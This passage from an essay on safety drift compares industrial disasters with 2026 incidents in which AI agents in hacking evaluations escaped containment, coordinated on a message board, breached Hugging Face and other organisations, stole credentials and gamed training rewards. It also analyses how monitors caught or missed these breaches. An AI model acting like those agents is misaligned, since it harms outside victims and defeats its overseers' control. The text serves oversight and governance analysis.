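$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^3$$

If *p* is 1 in 100 and *β* is 5%, the first term is 1 in 2,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million, so shared failures account for nearly all of the risk.

| Each safeguard fails | Share of failures that disable all three | All three fail |
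|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | None | 1 time in 1 million |
| 1 time in 10 | None | 1 time in 1,000 |
| 1 time in 100 | 5% | 1 time in 2,000 |
| 1 time in 10 | 5% | 1 time in 170 |

A budget cut, a rushed launch or a manager who dislikes bad news can weaken every safeguard at once. Adding another safeguard hardly helps if the same cause would disable it too.

The slip would also be hard to notice. With 100 attacks a year and independent safeguards, the developer should expect a disaster once in 10,000 years before the slip and once in ten years after it. Even after the slip, the chance of a year without a disaster is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%. Executives who judge their safeguards by the absence of disasters would probably see nothing wrong. If they tested each layer with 100 attacks, they would find about ten failures per layer, up from one before the slip.

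The invented deployment meets its limit of 1 in a million a year only if no more than 1 attempt in 1,000 gets through its safeguards. Suppose those safeguards are three independent layers that each fail 1 time in 10. If each layer's failure rate rises to 1 in 5, then 1 attempt in 125 gets through, and the risk is eight times the limit. The developer may still be meeting all its legal obligations, and its safety case is unchanged since approval.

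### The reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle on the lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, found a hole about the size of a pineapple. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. At that spot, the pressure was held in only by a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick, which was not designed to do so.

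The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had a good reputation with its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A 2004 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had therefore inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions about its condition.

Davis-Besse had plenty of warning signs. Staff saw boric acid on the lid during several refuelling shutdowns and did not remove it all. Acid deposits kept clogging the air coolers, and rust turned up in the filters of the radiation monitors. Managers repeatedly put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. In 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked for inspections by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse run until February 2002.

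FirstEnergy was breaking the rules, though its paperwork suggested it was complying. Its licence prohibited this kind of leak, and its own procedures required staff to clean off the acid and look for corrosion underneath. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about past inspections.

The NRC's own task force concluded in 2002 that the damage had been preventable. It blamed the company for neglecting safety problems, the industry for not following up what other plants had learned, and the NRC for failing to put together information it already had. The agency later estimated that the plant's condition had raised the chance of core damage over a year by about 6 in 1,000, which is 60 times the limit for American plants.

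### The injury rate at Texas City

Operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it on 23 March 2005. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people in or near temporary offices close by and injuring 180.

BP treated the low rate of personal injuries at its Texas City refinery as a sign that the plant was safe, although three workers had died there in 2004. The US Chemical Safety Board found in its 2007 report that the injury rate was misleading. It mostly reflects falls, cuts and similar accidents, and a plant can reduce those while its pipes corrode and its alarms stop working.

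On the day of the explosion, a level gauge gave operators a false reading and a separate alarm failed to sound. The operators also departed from the written start-up procedure, as was normal at the plant. Levels had risen too high during most earlier start-ups. The same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and managers had not investigated them. The company had also demanded large spending cuts.

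After the accident, the federal workplace-safety agency alleged that BP had committed more than 300 wilful violations. The agency had previously done little to inspect refineries for this kind of hazard, so BP could break the rules for years with little risk of being caught. The Chemical Safety Board traced the disaster to failings at every level of BP, including its board. A separate panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury figures for evidence that its processes were adequately controlled.

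### A celebration on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and from the rig's owner, Transocean, visited the *Deepwater Horizon* in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident that made anyone miss a day's work. That evening the well blew out. The explosion killed 11 people, and nearly five million barrels of oil leaked into the sea.

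The crew had just tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. They released the pressure and watched whether it came back, which would mean oil or gas was getting in. The pressure came back several times. They attributed this to the weight of fluid in the system, got a reassuring reading from a different pipe, and carried on.

The presidential commission on the spill pointed out in 2011 that federal regulations did not require this test, and that neither the regulations nor the industry's written standards explained how to run or interpret it. The crew could therefore misread the most important warning of the day without breaking any specific rule. The regulator later cited the companies for breaches that included failing to keep the well under control, but a breach of that duty is most obvious after a blowout.

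The commission found mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the cement contractor. It thought their risk management had failed so systematically that the whole industry's safety culture was in doubt. In spring 2011, Transocean told its shareholders that, by its injury statistics, 2010 had been its best year for safety.

These three cases show that an organisation can have a good record despite serious decay, but not how often this happens. Investigators study organisations where something went wrong, so we lack reports on others that may have drifted just as far but recovered or been lucky.

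### Organisations that stay alert

Some organisations do dangerous work for decades with very few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company to find out how. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew on this research in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). In what they call high-reliability organisations, people treat small failures as symptoms of something larger and distrust simple explanations. They keep track of how the work is really going, practise recovering from surprises, and let whoever knows most make urgent decisions, regardless of rank.

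In a well-known story, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. His superiors diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land, searched the deck until they found the tool, and commended him the next day at a formal ceremony. His mistake had been expensive, but they wanted other sailors to report theirs too.

Commercial aviation offers better evidence because its risks have been measured. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better aircraft explain part of this, but the industry also works hard to stay alert. American pilots can report their own errors confidentially to NASA and usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if the error was unintentional. Airlines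 check data from uneventful flights for signs of trouble. Crews also use simulators to practise emergencies that most pilots never meet in flight, which addresses the problem of rare targets by exposing crews to them more often.

Vigilance can fade even in aviation. *Navigating AI Compliance* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024) lists the Boeing 737 MAX among eleven historical failures, because two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019 exposed serious flaws in how Boeing had designed and certified it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other around the same airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years. Reports of these incidents existed, but nobody had acted on them in time.

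The sociologist Charles Perrow is more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argues that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. He also argues that extra safeguards can make things worse by adding complexity.

Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of dangerous incidents in what should have been an easy case for the optimists, since the armed forces had discipline, money and an obvious reason to be careful. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Somebody had wired the alarm wrongly at an airfield in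 Wisconsin, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan also found that the organisations often hid such incidents or remembered them as successes, and so learned less from them than the optimists would expect.

No American nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, so something must have worked. But several incidents ended well for reasons nobody had planned, and Sagan is right not to give the system credit for them. His evidence seems a better guide to frontier AI than the record of carrier crews and airline pilots, who repeat much the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly. AI developers change their models every few weeks, compete fiercely and have few accidents to learn from. They could still copy many of aviation's habits, but they shouldn't assume they will get the same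 results.

### Is complacency an explanation?

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel object to explaining errors with words like "complacency". An investigator who finds that an operator did not check a gauge may say that the operator was complacent, but the only evidence offered is the unchecked gauge. The word renames the error without explaining it, and no evidence could show the diagnosis to be wrong.

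Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had raised a related difficulty with calling somebody complacent, which requires knowing how often a good operator would have checked. A person watching ten gauges can check each one as often as its record justifies and still be looking at the wrong one when something fails.

Both criticisms are fair when investigators use the word after an accident. They apply less to the experiments, where researchers decide beforehand what counts as a miss and compare groups that differ only in how the machine behaves. A finding that people caught a third of the failures under one condition and four-fifths under another is not circular.

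The same test helps with the industrial cases. BP's managers watched injury rates, cut budgets and left eight releases uninvestigated. Those facts explain a good deal, and a company could change each of those practices. Calling the managers complacent adds almost nothing. Tkeshelashvili and Saade distinguish failures of individual performance from failures of procedure and of the institution, such as a lack of commitment at the top. Investigators who stop at "complacency" usually blame the performance of whoever was on shift.

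### What a rule can require

In 2011 the NRC published a policy statement on safety culture that asks people in the nuclear industry to "avoid complacency" and keep questioning existing conditions. It did not make this a regulation. That choice is understandable because an inspector can check that a safety meeting took place and who attended, but not whether anyone there was willing to be persuaded that something was wrong.

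A rule can still require tests that inattentive people tend to fail. Evans and colleagues suggest that a hospital could routinely slip scans with known cancers into its radiologists' work to measure how many they miss. A regulator could require AI developers to do the same with disguised attacks, at unannounced times and at a realistic rate, and to report the results for each safeguard separately.

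Such tests are better at measuring vigilance than at restoring it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which researchers tried several remedies for missed targets, including having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that inserted targets helped, but mainly when people were looking for the same kind of target. Reviewers tested only with familiar attacks might therefore stay alert to those and miss a new one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases worked no better than having two people screen every image.

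Rules can also counter drift. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen asks designers to state what safe operation depends on and to give operating staff visible indicators of its limits. An AI developer might write down that its safety case assumes staff answer alerts within ten minutes, and pause the service when they don't. Approvals could expire unless someone repeats the original tests and the results meet the original standard, because judging them against last year's results would repeat NASA's mistake.

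The US Navy has made this kind of rule work. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. The last was the *Thresher*, which sank with 129 people aboard. The Navy then set up the SUBSAFE programme, which requires documented proof that critical parts and repairs meet the standard, audits by people outside the chain of production, and yearly training that includes the story of the *Thresher*. It has since lost one submarine, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not certified under the programme. But SUBSAFE covers a narrow set of hazards, mainly flooding and failure to surface, in machines the Navy understands well.

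A rule can require only the outward signs of vigilance, but some signs are much harder to fake than others. An inattentive team can easily produce a training record but would find it quite hard to catch an unannounced attack. Any indicator can mislead once managers care more about the figure than about what it measures, as happened at BP, so someone outside the company has to keep checking whether it still reflects vigilance.

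Inspectors can lose vigilance too. At Davis-Besse, NRC inspectors saw signs of leakage and corrosion before anyone found the hole, but did not recognise how important the signs were.

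## Lapses at AI developers in 2026 and what they show

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of the problem more than six weeks earlier. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of the incident, which makes the case good evidence on whether AI developers can lose vigilance as FirstEnergy and BP did.

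### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It assumed that the agents, each a copy of a model working on one task, could not reach the open internet or communicate with one another, but they could do both. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

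OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026) gives the dates:

| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | No response recorded |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
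| 4–5 July | An internal software server failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and warned the software's maker |
| 7 July | None | Resumed its hacking tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking about its own data |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual activity again | Began stopping the tests that day |
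| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is the hardest to defend, because the responders had already worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff made that decision. One possible explanation is that they thought the activity was normal, since a hacking test is meant to produce activity that looks like hacking.

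The response on 5 July was much more serious, but it dealt with the damaged server, not the agents' cooperation. OpenAI writes that the significance of the message board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time. An internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had seen it eight days earlier. Like the NRC before Davis-Besse, OpenAI had the information but had not connected it. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day.

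Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents nine days after they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face, and told Hugging Face the same day.

OpenAI was slow to respond even to the alert it acted on. The security tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

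Most of this timeline rests on OpenAI's own account, though the security company CrowdStrike helped it check key findings. The outside investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risks of advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their experiments. They mostly studied how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set this period, which left out the May warning. Their remit also excluded OpenAI's own investigation. The admissions in the table are probably reliable, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing details about itself, but it has more reason to leave things out.

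### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency, the evaluations dated back to April, at least three months before the disclosure. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reported that the models had stolen login credentials and uploaded malware to legitimate code repositories while trying to complete their security tests. Anthropic attributed the problem to a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had admitted that their incidents went further than they first reported, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (Kobie, 2026).

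Outside evaluators can be a source of risk as well as a check on it. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described an incident involving Irregular, a testing contractor, as separate from the Hugging Face breach. Irregular has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. This does not show that Irregular caused Anthropic's incidents, but a failure at a contractor that serves several developers can affect all of them.

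Suppose that three developers each use a different contractor, and that each contractor independently has a 10% chance of setting up a test wrongly in a given year. The chance that all three developers are affected in the same year is 1 in 1,000. If they share one contractor that makes the same mistake for all of them, the chance is 1 in 10. The average number of developers affected is the same in both cases. With a shared contractor, no developer can learn from another's better arrangement, but one correction fixes the problem for all three.

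Government evaluators have had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking evaluation more than 100 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, according to ITWeb's *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy*. In one run, the agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, but the project's volunteer maintainer rejected it. The institute has no product to sell, so commercial pressure cannot fully explain these failures.

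### The delay over Australia

On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a database of the country's health system in June (Chee, 2026, *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight*). The agent accessed a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems*, in The Indian Express, describes an Australian target as a government statistics portal, which sounds less alarming than a health database.

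About three months passed between the access and Albanese's announcement, so OpenAI could have known for at most that long before the Australian public was told. It may have discovered the access much later than June. Slow discovery would suggest poor monitoring, while slow notification would suggest poor judgement about what the company owed Australia. OpenAI has since published findings and commitments in "How we will do better for Australia", which is listed on its *Safety Systems* page.

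Prompt notification matters because victims often do not notice a breach. India's cybersecurity agency warned in October that AI agents being tested had gained access to live systems at Indian organisations. Yash Kadakia, an Indian security consultant, said the most damning line in the advisory was that none of the organisations had detected the access themselves. They learned of it because AI developers volunteered the information.

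### Eighteen minutes in September

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also extended its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, to training and evaluations. It had previously used them mainly on in-house coding and not on tests like ExploitGym.

The company also now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This shifts the burden of proof in the same way a safety case does, because staff now need a reason to let the activity continue, whereas in June they seem to have needed a reason to stop the test.

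In September, a configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet. OpenAI says its monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). In the summer, by contrast, 23 days passed between the first security alert and the discovery that agents had attacked Hugging Face. After the September breach, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

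OpenAI also replayed the July records through the new monitors. It reports that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the replay's designers already knew what had happened and could have tuned the monitors to catch it. The 30-minute figure also depends on which event counts as the escape. OpenAI's timeline shows agents on the internet about 76 hours before they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face, so the replay seems to count from a later event.

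Two successes are also very few. If a monitor catches a share *d* of all breaches, the chance that it catches two out of two is *d*<sup>2</sup>. Setting this at 5% gives

$$d = \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$$

Even if both cases were fair tests, they would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a monitor that catches fewer than about 22% of breaches. Nobody can count the breaches a monitor missed without finding them another way.

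Other evidence is mixed. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that METR and Redwood tested the strengthened safeguards for three weeks and found a number of weaknesses. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the test. The monitors also depend partly on models' written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found that the reasoning of its new model, Astra, could reveal substantially less about misbehaviour. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the company dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups. That could weaken oversight or bring it closer to daily work, depending on whether the new groups have the same authority.

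OpenAI has also published a framework for reporting misalignment, with six initial reports. Some safety researchers consider the framework inadequate because it is voluntary, so a company can stop reporting just when it has something serious to disclose.

### Neglect or surprise

Many security professionals blame the developers. *The Agents Didn’t Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026) reports that half a dozen told CSO Online in October that the laboratories had skipped security basics and that the escapes were not evidence of misalignment. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable argues in TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026) that the word "rogue" gives companies a scapegoat for poor engineering. In IT Brew's *Should IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?*, another executive, Raj Ananthanpillai, calls the OpenAI case "purely governance and operational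 failure".

The other explanation is that the models could do things nobody could reasonably have expected. SC Media's commentary *Seven controls enterprise teams need in place* argues that OpenAI had serious controls, but that they were not enough against agents able to find paths the designers had not anticipated. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

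Both OpenAI and its critics have an interest in how this question is answered. Several of the critics sell security products, and they have a stronger case for those products if ordinary controls would have worked. OpenAI looks less careless if its models' abilities were unforeseeable, but it does not rely entirely on that excuse. According to CyberScoop, it called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

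One way to tell surprise from neglect is to ask whether ordinary good practice would have removed the weakness. The evidence from July is mixed. Some of the flaws that the agents used were unknown even to the software's maker, which supports surprise. But OpenAI had given many separate tasks the same credentials, was running a machine with a publicly known flaw, and had not switched on monitors that it already used elsewhere, all of which look like neglect. Anthropic's case fits neglect better, because the tests were set up wrongly. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues more generally that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit.

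Given the timing of the warnings, neglect is a better explanation for the breach than surprise, though unexpected ability made the consequences much worse. Surprise may explain why agents reached the internet in May, but by 27 June OpenAI's responders had traced suspicious activity to the test and knew about the message board. From then on, OpenAI could not fairly plead surprise, because it had already seen the behaviour and only needed to take it seriously. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

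Neither explanation covers the training or the test itself. OpenAI found 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had solved, and the test's creators have said that some may be impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had also accidentally rewarded some cheating during training, and the research model had probed its surroundings more often as training went on. Better security would have contained that behaviour but would not have removed its cause.

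### Whether staff had become complacent

The published record shows that OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged an alert, that knowledge of the message board did not reach the right people, and that useful monitors were not running. It does not show that staff had once handled such alerts more carefully and had since relaxed. That they had become complacent is therefore an inference, and other explanations also fit.

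One problem was that nobody had clear responsibility. OpenAI says that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and it is now specifying who can decide to pause an activity. An employee with no rule for a new kind of event may make a bad decision even when paying full attention.

Normalisation of deviance is also plausible. OpenAI describes cheating by models in tests as a common, long-standing problem and says it has patched most cases. Staff who had seen hundreds of harmless cheats might have treated the message board as another. But Diane Vaughan could make that argument about NASA because she had its internal records. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators of AI incidents to be able to interview staff, see complete transcripts and rerun the models. The best evidence on whether deviance had become normal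 would be interviews with the people on call on 27 June and a log of how they had handled earlier alerts.

### What each standard would have required

The documented legal claims do not establish that any of these companies broke the law. Hugging Face reported a crime before it knew who was responsible, and its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. ITWeb reports that several US state attorneys have subpoenaed OpenAI and asked it to preserve its records, but a subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding of wrongdoing. The events of July therefore cannot be judged under the legal-compliance standard until a court or regulator decides whether OpenAI met its obligations, including its duty of care.

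| Incident | Documented claim | Standards that would have asked for more beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Report to law enforcement; state subpoenas | ALARP, capability thresholds applied before testing, a safety case |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Anthropic's admission of unauthorised access | ALARP, a safety case covering the contractor |
| The Australian portal | Albanese's statement that an agent breached it | A safety case, and consent from those exposed |

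Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping the test on 27 June for a proper investigation would have cost OpenAI $1 million, and that a breach of another company would do $100 million of harm. Cost-benefit analysis would require stopping if that removed more than a 1 in 100 chance of a breach. ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10 would lower the threshold to 1 in 1,000. After that alert, it would have been hard to argue that the chance was lower than that. For Anthropic, checking that the test environment was really closed would have cost very little.

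A capability threshold would have helped only if it applied before testing. Developers usually run tests like ExploitGym to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, so they may learn that a model needs strong containment only after testing it without that containment. To avoid this, they would have to choose the level of containment before the test, using a forecast based on earlier models and a margin for error.

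The comparative standard would have been the least demanding. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reported that agents at Meta and at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also broken out of containment. OpenAI could therefore have argued that its precautions were no worse than its rivals', but that would not have helped Hugging Face.

A safety case for the tests would have had to include two claims, that the agents could not reach the internet and that they could not reach one another, and a plan for what the company would do if either proved false. The May observation contradicted both claims. Under the guidelines that OpenAI adopted in September, such a discovery should trigger a plan for pausing the affected runs. Even strong evidence of safety would not have replaced consent, and neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had agreed to be exposed to an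 American company's experiments.

These lapses mostly occurred during testing and training, when models can have fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. OpenAI estimates that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software it supplies to customers. A standard that covered only public release would therefore have applied to the models in their safer form, and only after the damage was done. It would never have applied to the research model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.
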